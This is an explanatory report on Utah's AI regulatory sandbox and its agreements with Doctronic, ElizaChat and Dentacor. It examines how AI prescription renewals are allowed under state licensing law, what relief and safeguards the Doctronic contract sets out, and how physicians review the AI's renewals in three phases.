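# Utah's Doctronic approval and state AI sandboxes for the licensed professions

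## What is a regulatory sandbox, and why does it matter for licensed professions?

On 6 January 2026, Utah became the first US state to announce approval of a programme in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system could renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. A renewal is a new authorisation to continue a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. The company Doctronic would run the system inside the state's regulatory sandbox, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a government relaxes named rules for a chosen company, for a limited time and under supervision, to test a product.

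Doctronic needed the state's help because state laws much older than AI allow only licensed people to decide that a patient should stay on a prescription medicine. Only a human being can hold such a licence.

### Licences and unlicensed practice

In the United States, the states rather than the federal government decide who may work as a physician, nurse, pharmacist or lawyer. In Utah, the Division of Professional Licensing (the Division) licenses and disciplines members of most of these professions, with advice on medicine from a Medical Licensing Board. Lawyers are an exception because the highest court in most states controls admission to the bar.

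The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* chapter defines a licence as an authorisation that the state grants to an individual who meets personal qualifications, and that the individual must hold before doing the work for pay. Medicine and law require a licence in this sense. State certification is weaker because it protects only a title. Anyone may do the work, but only a certified person may use the words "state certified".

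State licensing laws use terms that describe people, such as "individual" and "personal qualifications." *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, from the law firm Quarles, observes that these laws assume a human license holder and that some legislatures have begun to state that assumption explicitly. Since 1 January 2026, for example, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title.

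Utah's prohibition on unlicensed practice, in the Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* section, applies to anyone who practises a licensed profession without a licence, attempts to, or claims to. It also covers employers who knowingly hire unlicensed practitioners, licence holders who knowingly let someone else use their authority, and anyone who aids in issuing a prescription without the power to prescribe. Unless a statute or rule provides otherwise, liability in the Division's civil and administrative cases is strict, so the Division need not prove intent or carelessness. A software company therefore cannot easily get around the prohibition by using a doctor's licence.

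These provisions could apply to a computer program. The Utah Code defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating or prescribing for any human disease "by any means or instrumentality", and it defines osteopathic medicine in nearly the same words. Under the medical definition, diagnosing includes reaching a conclusion from information that another person supplies, whether or not the two ever meet. A program that asks a patient questions on a phone and decides to continue a blood-pressure drug fits that description rather well. The definition does refer to acts "by an individual", so a company could argue that its program does not practise medicine, though I doubt that argument would succeed.

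The ban on aiding an unauthorised prescription applies to any person involved, including those who build and run the program. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, another law firm's note on the Utah pilot, lists as its first legal concern that the system takes actions the law reserves for licensed professionals.

Legal software faces the same obstacle. A program can explain what an eviction notice is, much as a library book does, but it comes close to practising law when it tells a particular tenant which defence to raise and drafts the filing.

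Newer AI statutes do not remove the difficulty. Utah's generative AI chapter requires licensed professionals to disclose certain high-risk uses of AI, such as those that involve health data or medical advice, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. Under the same provision, anyone who provides regulated services through generative AI must still meet every requirement of the occupation. A company could therefore comply fully with the AI statute and still be guilty of unlicensed practice. To avoid this, it can keep a licensed human making each decision, persuade the legislature to change the law, or ask the state to relax the law temporarily.

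### A model from British finance

The idea of asking for temporary relief came from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, where there was a similar legal barrier. A firm that provides financial services there without authorisation commits a crime, and Ferguson (2016), in *FCA's regulation and innovation presentation*, listed that offence as the obstacle new firms face in testing. After studying the problem at the Treasury's request, the FCA proposed in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) a "safe space" where businesses could try out products without immediately bearing all the normal regulatory consequences. The sandbox opened in June 2016 and supported 50 firms from 146 applications in its first two cohorts, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*.

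The FCA's argument was largely about delay. The regulator cited evidence that regulatory uncertainty can lengthen time to market by about a third, reducing a product's lifetime revenue by about 8%. Those figures came from a study of medical technology rather than financial services. They give a reason to want a faster route to market, but they don't show that a sandbox provides one.

To get in, a firm had to offer something new, show a likely benefit to consumers, and explain why it needed the sandbox. The FCA's first example was automated investment advice. A firm would offer its advice to a limited number of customers, and human advisers would review each recommendation before any transaction went through, so the firm could compare its algorithm with human judgement. Utah's prescribing pilots start in much the same way. At first, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's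 *Frequently Asked Questions*, a physician reviews every renewal the AI recommends before it reaches a pharmacist.

One of the FCA's tools transfers less well to the United States. The FCA planned to give unauthorised firms a restricted authorisation that covered only the test, and to lift the restrictions once the firm met the full requirements. A company can hold a financial authorisation, but software cannot complete the training that a medical licence requires. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office), which runs the state's sandbox, is explicit that its agreements do not license AI companies to practise a profession. Utah instead holds off applying certain rules to them.

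According to the Datasphere Initiative, which studies sandboxes, American states used them mainly for finance before Utah, Texas and Delaware set up versions for AI. Regulatory sandboxes are sometimes confused with the "operational" sandboxes that universities and companies run, which are secure computing environments for trying out models and data. Harvard has one for its staff and students. Operational sandboxes don't involve a government relaxing any rules, so they have no bearing on unlicensed practice.

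### Four kinds of relief

Regulators can relax a rule in several ways, and the choice matters most when something goes wrong.

A waiver suspends or changes a rule for one firm, so conduct that would have breached the rule is permitted. The FCA could waive one of its own rules if compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not serve the rule's purpose, provided the waiver did not harm the FCA's objectives. Texas uses waivers in its AI sandbox. Neither a state agency nor the attorney general can hold a participant responsible for violating a waived rule, according to *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University.

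A promise not to enforce a rule leaves the rule in force. The FCA's version was a letter in which it promised to take no action over a test, provided the firm kept to the agreed conditions. The promise bound only the FCA, so the firm remained liable to its customers. The FCA also intended to send these letters only where it was reasonably satisfied that the test broke no rules. They could therefore reassure a firm that was unsure whether its test was allowed, but a firm whose product plainly breached a rule needed a waiver.

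A cure period gives a company time to fix a breach before it faces a penalty. For example, if a company's chatbot fails to show a notice that its agreement with the state requires, the company might have thirty days to add the notice and avoid a fine. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) lists cure periods and reduced fines among the terms that a Utah agreement may include. Cure periods suit paperwork much better than medicine, because a company cannot take back a tablet that a patient has swallowed.

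A safe harbour describes in advance the conduct that the state will treat as good enough. Utah's generative AI chapter has one, which bars the state from bringing an enforcement action over the chapter's disclosure duties if the AI clearly discloses what it is at the start of the interaction and throughout it. Nobody has to apply, sign a contract or send in reports, and the protection has no end date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) groups safe harbours with affirmative defences, which a defendant must raise and prove once a case has begun.

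Utah's sandbox takes the form of a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract among a company, the Office and the relevant regulator that sets out which rules the state will not enforce and on what conditions. An agreement can combine several kinds of relief. The Office insists that the agreement affects only the state's administrative enforcement and does not protect against a patient's lawsuit.

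In every version of the sandbox, a regulator can relax only rules it has authority over. The FCA could not waive requirements that came from European Union law, and a Utah agency cannot waive federal law.

### States as laboratories

The usual defence of letting one state go first comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 Supreme Court case. From 1925 Oklahoma required a licence to make and sell ice, and a state commission could refuse a newcomer if the existing plants met local needs. The New State Ice Company, which had a licence, sued to stop Ernest Liebmann from operating without one. The Court sided with Liebmann. Brandeis wrote, as quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, that one "courageous State" could, if its people wished, "serve as a laboratory" and test new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

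Brandeis wanted to protect a state's experiment with a licensing law, whereas Utah's experiment suspends part of one, so both sides of the present argument can cite him. Liebmann's lawyers told the Court that the ice law's sole purpose was to protect the ice company and a few other large interests from competition, a complaint that critics of professional licensing still make.

The lawyers also disagreed about the results of the experiment, which shows how little a trial may teach. In the report of the case, the US Supreme Court's *Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories* (1932), counsel for the ice company points out that conditions in the trade had noticeably improved since 1925 and gives most of the credit to the law. Opposing counsel replies that the ice makers could and should have made the same improvements without it. Years of experience did not settle the matter, because the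 lawyers could compare Oklahoma before and after the law but could not show what would have happened there without it.

For others to learn from a trial, it must include a comparison, such as AI renewals against physician renewals for similar patients and the same medicines. The parties must fix the measures before the first patient enrols, because they may be tempted to choose flattering ones afterwards. Someone other than the company must check the numbers, and the state must publish them, including any failures. The FCA's plan covered part of this. The firm and the regulator agreed on outcome measures before the test, the firm wrote a final report, the FCA reviewed it, and the firm then decided whether to launch. The firm and the regulator learn from this process, but officials in other jurisdictions learn only what those two make public.

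The FCA warned that relying on volunteers can also distort a test's results, because cautious customers may refuse to take part and customers who know about the test may behave differently. Patients who choose to renew a prescription through an AI may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than those who phone the clinic. A low rate of harm among them would therefore be weaker evidence that the service is safe for other patients.

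Utah has at least promised to collect the right kind of evidence. The Department of Commerce said the pilot would track timeliness of refills, adherence to treatment, access, satisfaction, safety, workflow and cost, and that it would share the findings publicly. The Office says it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence, which should help it judge whether a rule needs updating and how.

Brandeis's other condition, that the rest of the country runs no risk, is harder to meet. The ice business was local because ice was too expensive to ship and melted on the way, as a footnote to his dissent explains. A prescription written in one state, however, can be taken to a pharmacy in another. Quarles asks how an out-of-state pharmacy should treat a renewal that an AI generated under Utah's policy, and finds the answer uncertain wherever the law does not address AI prescribing.

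### Five tests of a governance model

A single state pilot is only a permit for one company. Trials like this would have to pass five tests to be a way of governing AI in the licensed professions.

1. Several states have the legal power to run them. A legislature must have authorised some agency to relax licensing rules for AI; a task force or a governor's speech is not enough.
2. Companies use that power. An empty sandbox produces no evidence, and with a single participant it is hard to separate the merits of the rule from the merits of the company.
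3. States publish the results in a form that outsiders can check. This means counts, definitions and errors, with an account of who verified them. A press release about a successful pilot would fail.
4. Trials lead to general rules. If a trial goes well, the legislature or the regulator changes the law for everyone who can meet the standard. If it goes badly, the old rule stays, with better reasons behind it. Extending one company's contract does neither.
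5. Other states or the federal government accept the results. A second state might admit a product on the strength of the first state's data, or a federal regulator might rely on a trial in a decision of its own. Otherwise a company with a proven product has to begin again at each state line, and the country is left with a patchwork, in which one AI product faces different legal duties in different states.

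## How does Utah's regulatory mitigation work?

Utah's power to relax licensing rules for AI comes from Senate Bill 149, which Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss sponsored in 2024. The bill created the Office, and its sandbox provisions make up Title 13, chapter 72 of the Utah Code, the *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024). House Bill 320 rewrote much of the chapter and established the current procedure when it took effect on 6 May 2026.

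### Applying and signing

Anyone who uses or wants to use an AI product in Utah may apply. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions influence real or virtual environments, which covers X-ray software as well as chatbots. The Office will consider products from any field where a state rule hinders their use. It attributes the concentration of clinical products partly to the state's heavy regulation of medicine.

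An applicant must show the Office that it has the technical skill to run the product responsibly, enough money to meet its obligations during the test, and an effective plan to monitor and reduce the risks. It must also show that the size and length of the test suit those risks, and that the product offers "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks" from relaxed enforcement.

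That last requirement is a low bar, because a company meets it if the benefits *may* outweigh the risks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* describes a stricter test to the public, in which the likely benefits must outweigh the risks. A company with a promising but doubtful product could therefore meet the statutory test and fail the Office's version.

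An application has eight steps, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. After an informal conversation, the company sends a proposal of 2 to 10 pages and meets the Office. It then writes a second proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, covering the product's clinical scope, its technology and the plan for managing risk. The Office reviews this proposal internally, sends it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience, and meets the company again. The company then provides its insurance policy, privacy policy and customer terms, along with a demonstration version of the product, which the staff try to make fail. The last two steps are negotiating the contract and signing it. Schedule A of the contract sets out the regulatory relief, and Schedule B reproduces the long proposal without its trade secrets. The Office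 promises to publish both schedules.

An applicant does not need to have every safeguard working by then. The Office generally accepts "concrete commitments" to build features later, so the state may approve some safeguards before they are built.

The Office can grant relief only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs. That agency is usually the Division. A regulator that thinks a test is unsafe can therefore stop it by refusing to sign.

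### What an agreement can change

Under the statute, an agreement lets a company use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere" with that use. It can include cure periods, reduced fines and other terms that suit the product. It must specify limits on how the company uses the product, the safeguards, the regulatory relief, any disclosures to consumers and the reports that the Office needs for its audits. The Office must carry out those audits regularly while the agreement lasts.

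Every legal duty that the contract does not expressly waive or modify stays in force. A company that obtained relief from the rule on who may prescribe but overlooked a separate rule on patient records would have no protection if it broke the records rule.

A first agreement can last up to 12 months. The company can request another 12 months if it does so at least 30 days before the agreement expires, and the Office must answer before the expiry date. The Office may grant two extensions, for a maximum of three years in total.

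The Office may also end an agreement at any time and for any reason. The company has no property right in its place in the program, so it has little ground for complaint if removed. The Office can immediately remove a company that breaks the law or the contract, and the company then faces the usual civil and criminal penalties. The state does not endorse the product or accept liability for harm it causes.

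### The learning laboratory

The agreements are part of a programme formally called the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory. The Office treats this as the legal name of the sandbox, but the statute gives the laboratory a wider job. It must study the risks and benefits of AI, encourage responsible deployment, work with AI companies to evaluate existing and proposed rules, and recommend legislation.

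The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy uses a learning agenda to name the subjects it intends to study. Its *Policy Work* lists mental health for 2024 and, for 2025, data provenance, meaning how people can tell whether an image or document is authentic. The 2026 agenda covers healthcare AI, liability, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as booking or buying on a person's behalf.

The contracts have not closely followed the agenda. Utah made its dental and prescribing agreements in 2025, when the agenda's published subject was data provenance, and added healthcare only the next year. The 2024 statute required the Office to consider a product's relevance to the agenda when choosing participants, but HB 320 removed that requirement. The contracts now depend largely on which companies apply, so a legislature that needs evidence on a particular licensing rule may have to wait for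 an application from a company with a commercial interest in changing it.

Before 30 November each year, the Office must report to the legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee. The report covers the proposed agenda, the laboratory's findings, participation and outcomes, the agreements the Office has signed, and the legislation it recommends. The first, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024), was a set of slides. It listed one agreement, the Office's first, which was signed that year and was too new to have results. It gave more space to proposed legislation, including a general safe harbour from unlicensed-practice laws and certain negligence claims for developers of advanced mental-health AI. To qualify, a developer might have to follow clinical best practice, keep humans overseeing the product until its safety was established,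 monitor for bad outcomes and undergo an outside safety audit.

Participants report much more often than the Office does. They send data and meet the staff every month, and by the end of the eleventh month they submit an annual report, which may ask for an extension or a change in the law. The Office also expects a public report or announcement each quarter, which should compare how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI with how often they disagree with one another. The comparison is useful because a 5% disagreement rate with the AI would look poor if two physicians differed on 1% of cases, but rather good if they differed on 10%. The statute does not require these quarterly reports, so the Office could stop asking for them without consulting the legislature.

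### What House Bill 320 changed

HB 320 widened the programme and left more of its terms to negotiation. The Utah Legislature's enrolled bill shows the main changes, with deleted wording in brackets.

| Subject | 2024 text | Since 6 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies that can sign | State agencies | State agencies, the courts, public education institutions and local governments |
| Kinds of agreement | Regulatory mitigation | Regulatory mitigation and joint interpretation |
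| Longest total term | 24 months | 36 months |
| Limits on the number of users and on location | Each agreement must specify them | An agreement may include them |
| Consumer disclosures and reports for audits | Absent from the list of compulsory terms | Compulsory terms |
| Data use and cybersecurity | The Office must set criteria by rule | No specific duty to make such rules |
| Benchmarks and outcomes | The Office must set benchmarks with participants and assess outcomes | No separate duty, though the annual report must still cover outcomes |

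Adding the courts matters most for the legal profession. Courts usually control admission to the bar, so a programme that could sign agreements only with state agencies was a poor fit for legal software. The judiciary can now be a party to an agreement, as the Division can.

A joint interpretation agreement clarifies how an existing law applies to an AI product without waiving it. For example, a company that makes software for tenants might ask the courts and the Office to confirm that explaining an eviction notice does not count as practising law. The same time limits apply to these agreements, so a company could lose the state's written interpretation after three years even if the law had not changed.

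The bill also changed the definition of regulatory mitigation, whose first element is now permission to act despite a law. The 2024 version included restitution to users, cure periods, reduced fines and "other terms tailored to identified issues" of the technology, but did not mention this permission. Utah's agreement with Doctronic began in October 2025, under the older wording.

Lawmakers put some limits on the expansion. In February 2026, a House committee added the limit of two extensions (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). But the statute no longer requires the Office to set benchmarks and assess outcomes, which is a step backwards for a programme that exists to gather evidence. The Office still requires benchmarks in its contracts, and it tells the public that every agreement must state how many people can use the product and where. Since May 2026, however, the statute has not required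 the Office to do either.

The Utah Code's *Repeal dates* section (2025) repeals all of chapter 72 on 1 July 2027. The Utah Legislature (2025) had extended the Act to that date through Senate Bill 332, and HB 320, which has no expiry date of its own, did not change it. ETO's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* treats the deadline as a sign that Utah's whole arrangement is provisional.

Unless the legislature acts again, the repeal will remove the Office, the learning laboratory, the power to make agreements and the duty to report on them. Chapter 72 has no provision for agreements still running when the repeal takes effect. Any 12-month agreement that starts after 1 July 2026 would still be running then, even without an extension. The licensing laws would remain, so a company that relied on an agreement to avoid them would need to know whether the agreement survived the repeal.

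### ElizaChat and Dentacor

Before Doctronic, Utah tried regulatory mitigation on two smaller problems. ElizaChat, a Utah company, makes an app that schools can offer to teenagers to help them manage emotions, improve relationships and set goals. The Office announced its agreement with ElizaChat in December 2024, in a release that TechBuzz News (2024) carried.

ElizaChat did not receive permission to provide therapy, but a chatbot that talks to teenagers about their feelings might stray into "the practice of mental health therapy", which requires a licence. If that happened inadvertently, the company would have 30 days to correct the problem, and would have to connect the user with a licensed therapist and provide support to limit any effects. It also had to refer severe cases to a trusted adult, and consumer protection law still applied in full.

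The cure period has the same weakness here as it would for a drug, because the company cannot take back what the app has already told a distressed fourteen-year-old. That child's protection depends on the app detecting the problem and transferring the conversation to a person.

ElizaChat planned to begin with trusted testers, including staff of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and then expand gradually. The Office's *ElizaChat* describes a phased rollout in participating school districts, with parental consent, limits on topics and regular reports to the state. It gives no figures for users, escalations or breaches. In 2025 the Office's director, Zach Boyd, said in Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director* that the company was sharing data and discussing safety and compliance with the state, and that the Office had learned from this. His account is evidence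 of cooperation, but it doesn't show whether the app helped anyone or how often it crossed the line into therapy.

The second agreement, which Government Technology dates to May 2025, relaxed a supervision rule for Dentacor, which sends mobile dental hygiene clinics to shelters, recovery programmes and transitional housing. Under the Utah Code's *Dental hygienist practice standards*, hygienists ordinarily work under a dentist's supervision and follow a dentist's treatment plan, which limits how many patients a mobile clinic can treat.

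For 12 months, Dentacor's hygienists could diagnose certain conditions with the help of AI that reads dental X-rays. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Dentacor* sets out the terms. The hygienist and the AI must reach the same diagnosis, and any disagreement goes to a dentist. Patients must give informed consent, only a limited set of procedures is allowed, and the company must report monthly. The state may end the relief immediately if the company fails to meet these requirements.

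In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026), Boyd hypothesized that if X-ray software is now good enough, some diagnosis and treatment planning can move from dentists to hygienists who work with it. The claim is testable, and requiring the hygienist and the AI to agree is sensible, but their agreement does not prove that either is right. Both may miss the same cavity, or the hygienist may defer to the software. To find such errors, a dentist would have to examine a sample of cases in which the two agreed. The Office's account of the pilot does not mention such a check and reports no results.

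Utah granted broader relief with each contract. ElizaChat got time to correct an accidental breach, and Dentacor got permission for licensed hygienists to do more than their licences normally allow. With Doctronic, the state agreed not to take enforcement action over a system that would eventually renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one first. Utah made this agreement before its accounts of the first two pilots had included any results.

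### Boyd's case for individual contracts

Boyd, a professor at Brigham Young University, argues mainly that regulation moves slowly. Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive that regulators risk getting "stuck". The Office wanted companies to be able to proceed "without waiting years and years for the government to figure itself out", while the state still managed risks to the public. In MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*, Boyd predicted that Congress would be "incredibly slow-moving" on AI if it accomplished anything at all, and called the states "the laboratories of democracy".

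Boyd wants the state to be involved early with new technology. In the interview with Government Technology, Boyd gave the example of social media, which spread so widely under light regulation that governments now struggle to regulate it. A contract lets the state temporarily relax a law in ways it is "comfortable with" and learn from the company while the product is still small. It also brings together people who might otherwise never talk. Boyd said the Office had connected ElizaChat with regulators to work out a framework for protecting consumers.

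Much of this supports temporary relief in general, which Utah could also offer through a rule open to every company that met its conditions. The better argument for individual contracts is that early products differ too much for one set of conditions. For example, requiring a hygienist and an AI to agree on an X-ray would be useless for a chatbot for teenagers, and requiring parental consent would do little for an adult in a homeless shelter. That argument weakens once several companies offer the same service, and critics object that company-specific waivers do not scale.

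## What may Doctronic's AI do, and under what conditions?

Utah's contract with Doctronic consists of a short main text and three schedules. Schedule A contains the regulatory relief, and Schedule B is Doctronic's proposal, which became binding when the parties signed. Schedule C is the formulary, the list of medicines that the system may renew.

The published copy, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is the signed version despite its title. Boyd and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, signed on 23 October 2025, and Mark Steinagel, the Division's director, signed the next day. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

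The contract runs for 12 months from the last signature, and Doctronic may request one extension of up to 12 more. The statute now allows two extensions, so a second would probably require amending the contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that any continuation past October 2026 would need its decision and would not be automatic.

### The relief in Schedule A

Schedule A allows Doctronic, while the contract lasts, to use its AI to authorise the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription and send it to a pharmacist licensed in the state. The Division promises not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against this use. The promise covers only the renewals that Schedule B describes, and only while Doctronic keeps to the contract. If the system renewed a medicine not on the formulary, the Division could treat that as unlicensed practice.

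The Division also agrees not to enforce Utah's separate telehealth rules if the AI meets a modified set of a telehealth provider's duties. For example, Doctronic's own protocol in Schedule B replaces the general legal standard for two duties. The AI meets the duty to document a patient's relevant history and symptoms by following the protocol's questioning, and the duty to make suitable referrals by following its escalation steps.

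The contract exempts the AI entirely from one telehealth duty, which is to "generate, maintain, and make available" the patient's medical records. In Schedule B, Doctronic does promise to log every decision point and keep the log available for review. A state auditor could therefore trace a renewal, but the patient's regular doctor might never hear about it. Utah seems to have noticed this gap, since its *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board list improved requirements for health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot, though without details.

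The Division also promises not to act against a provider who relies on the AI, if the provider's only role is to be the named prescriber and the provider does not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. The promise covers the rules on unprofessional conduct as well as unlicensed practice. It does not protect a physician who takes over an escalated case and talks to the patient. Arguably, it also does not protect a physician who reviews renewals before they go out, since that physician is doing more than serving as the named prescriber.

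The contract cites the conduct rules for physicians as part of Title 59 of the Utah Code, but the link beside the citation leads to the correct section in Title 58. A court would probably treat this as a typo.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that its clinical agreements leave the licensing standards for the responsible professionals "untouched". The wording of those standards has not changed, but the Division has agreed not to enforce some of them against Doctronic's named prescribers.

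### What stays in force

Like Utah's other agreements, this one does not change federal law or patients' legal remedies. It also expressly preserves the laws on privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure. Only the Division has promised to refrain from enforcement, so other parts of the state government could still take Doctronic to court.

Doctronic must also protect the Office and the Division from claims arising from its work. The signed text has no insurance clause, although Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) tells patients that the programme carries malpractice insurance.

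Doctronic must secure patient data to the standard that Utah sets for government bodies. It may not sell the data or use it for advertising or other commercial purposes, even after removing everything that identifies the patient. It needs the Office's written approval to mention the contract in advertising.

The relief does not cover Doctronic's other products. Its free health chatbot and its $39 video visits with physicians remain subject to the ordinary rules.

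### Renewing a blood-pressure drug

Ruth, an invented patient, has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure for years and lives two hours from her doctor. At the pharmacy, she learns that she has no refills left. Staff following Doctronic's *Pharmacy Staff Scripts* offer her a QR code and explain that her doctor's office could take 24 to 72 hours to respond, while the AI usually takes a few minutes.

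Before the questions begin, Doctronic must tell Ruth who runs the service, that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use and share her data, and how to complain to the Office. She must acknowledge this before continuing. She confirms that she is in Utah, chooses a pharmacy there and opens a free account. An outside company then checks her identity to a federal standard. For this check, she uploads an ID and a selfie, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

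Schedule B next calls for a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks the name against her ID. If this fails, the system gives her an email address for technical support rather than passing her to a physician. Doctronic's *Prescription refills without the wait* describes a simpler step, in which patients select a medicine and the company verifies the active prescription. It doesn't mention a photograph.

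The system also queries Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If Ruth's label says 10 mg but her doctor raised the dose to 20 mg in the spring, the system must send her case to a provider licensed in Utah.

If the records agree, the AI works through eight subjects:

1. The medicine itself: its name, the dose, how often Ruth takes it and by what route.
2. The condition it treats, here high blood pressure.
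3. Whether it is working.
4. Side effects, such as the dry cough that lisinopril can cause.
5. Interactions with her other medicines and supplements, including potassium tablets.
6. Recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the blood tests that the drug calls for.
7. Allergies.
8. Symptoms related to the drug or the condition, such as dizziness.

Much of this depends on what Ruth remembers and chooses to report. The AI asks under the sixth heading whether she has completed her tests, but Schedule B does not require it to see the results. The third heading is also a problem, because Ruth may not feel any different when her blood pressure is high. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's system, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril.

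However, the fair comparison is with current practice. Doctronic points out in Schedule B that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact, and a doctor who approves a pharmacy's request between appointments has not measured Ruth's blood pressure either.

If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI may renew the lisinopril for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not change the dose or start another drug. In the pilot's first phase, a physician licensed in Utah checks the renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and may refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

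The AI must escalate cases that are complex, fall outside the guidelines, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication. Ruth can also ask for a human at any point. Schedule B refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for automatic escalation but gives no figures, so readers of the published contract can't tell how severe Ruth's dizziness must be before the AI sends her case to a physician.

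After a limited number of renewals, Ruth must see a clinician in person or by video. Schedule B doesn't state the number but ties it to the accepted standard of care for each medicine. The limit matters because physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on their other health problems, as Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) observes. If Ruth renews by phone for long enough, an overdue cancer screening may go unnoticed.

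In the pilot's first months, Ruth would also have paid a $4 fee, which the contract does not mention. Doctronic said the fee covered identity verification and retrieving medical records, according to Medical Economics (2026). But in Schedule B, the company promised that users would pay nothing to create an account or verify their identity, and that "Doctronic shall pay any and all fees". The company's page on the renewal programme, updated in July 2026, describes the service as currently free, while its page on prescription refills lists a $4 price.

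The cost to Doctronic matters more than the cost to Ruth. Medical Economics also reports that patients the AI does not clear can have a free video visit. Once physicians stop checking every case, escalations will therefore take up a doctor's time, while most approvals will not. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less, but the Doctronic contract has no such term.

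### The formulary

Schedule C has 192 numbered entries. Many are among the safest medicines, such as vitamin C, melatonin and stool softeners. Most of the rest are contraceptives or common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, depression and asthma.

Some of the drugs carry serious risks. Apixaban and rivaroxaban are anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. Clopidogrel and ticagrelor also raise the risk of bleeding. Other drugs require regular blood tests. Doctors check thyroid levels in patients who take levothyroxine, and potassium and kidney function in those who take spironolactone or lisinopril, the drug Ruth takes.

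Some secondary accounts make the list sound more cautious than it is. The law firm Hooper Lundy states that the pilot excludes "high-risk medications", but Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* has a section headed "Blood Thinners". *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the pilot excludes pain management drugs, but Schedule C includes ibuprofen, naproxen, celecoxib and several muscle relaxants. Becker's may have meant opioids, which the contract excludes because they are controlled substances.

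Still, the list omits several drugs for which a small dosing error can cause great harm, including warfarin, lithium, digoxin and methotrexate. I think it is a fairly ordinary primary-care list, though some entries deserve closer checks than others.

A bigger weakness is that Schedule C lists little besides each drug's name, uses and class. Almost no entries specify a form, and none specifies a strength or a maximum length of treatment. The list includes ketorolac, a strong anti-inflammatory painkiller, although the US label limits treatment with the tablets to five days and the shortest renewal under the contract is 30 days. The AI ought to refuse to renew ketorolac under its clinical guidelines, but the formulary would not prevent the renewal. Doctronic's public list, which supposedly leaves out injectables, includes an entry with the brand name Depo-Provera, a contraceptive injection.

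Not all the entries in Schedule C treat long-term illness; they include a cough-and-cold syrup and a treatment for diarrhoea. Yet Steinagel and Boyd wrote to the medical board that the system renews only prescriptions for "specific chronic conditions" (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

Butalbital, a barbiturate in a headache remedy, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause them, were removed from the list after the signing, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That leaves 190 medicines. Doctronic's public list also has 190, but it has included flecainide and omitted lidocaine patches, so a patient or pharmacist cannot rely on the total to know exactly what the AI may renew.

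### Three phases of review

Utah had little direct evidence about AI renewals when it signed the contract. In Schedule B, Doctronic cites its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2%. Urgent care usually involves a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on noticing whether a familiar treatment is still suitable. The study therefore provides little evidence of how the system would handle Ruth. To make up for this, the signed contract sets out three phases of physician review, as follows.

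| Phase | Cases | Physician review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | AI approval rate, agreement rate, successful transmission to pharmacies |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards | The same, plus escalations requested by patients and pharmacists |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

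In the first two phases, physicians assess whether each decision was clinically appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history, how well it screened for interactions, and how good its questions and reasoning were. In the third phase, Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system every year.

The largest change comes between phases one and two. In phase one, a physician can stop a bad renewal. In phase two, every case is still read, but Ruth may have collected her tablets by then. In phase three, at least nine in ten renewals get no physician review unless someone escalates them.

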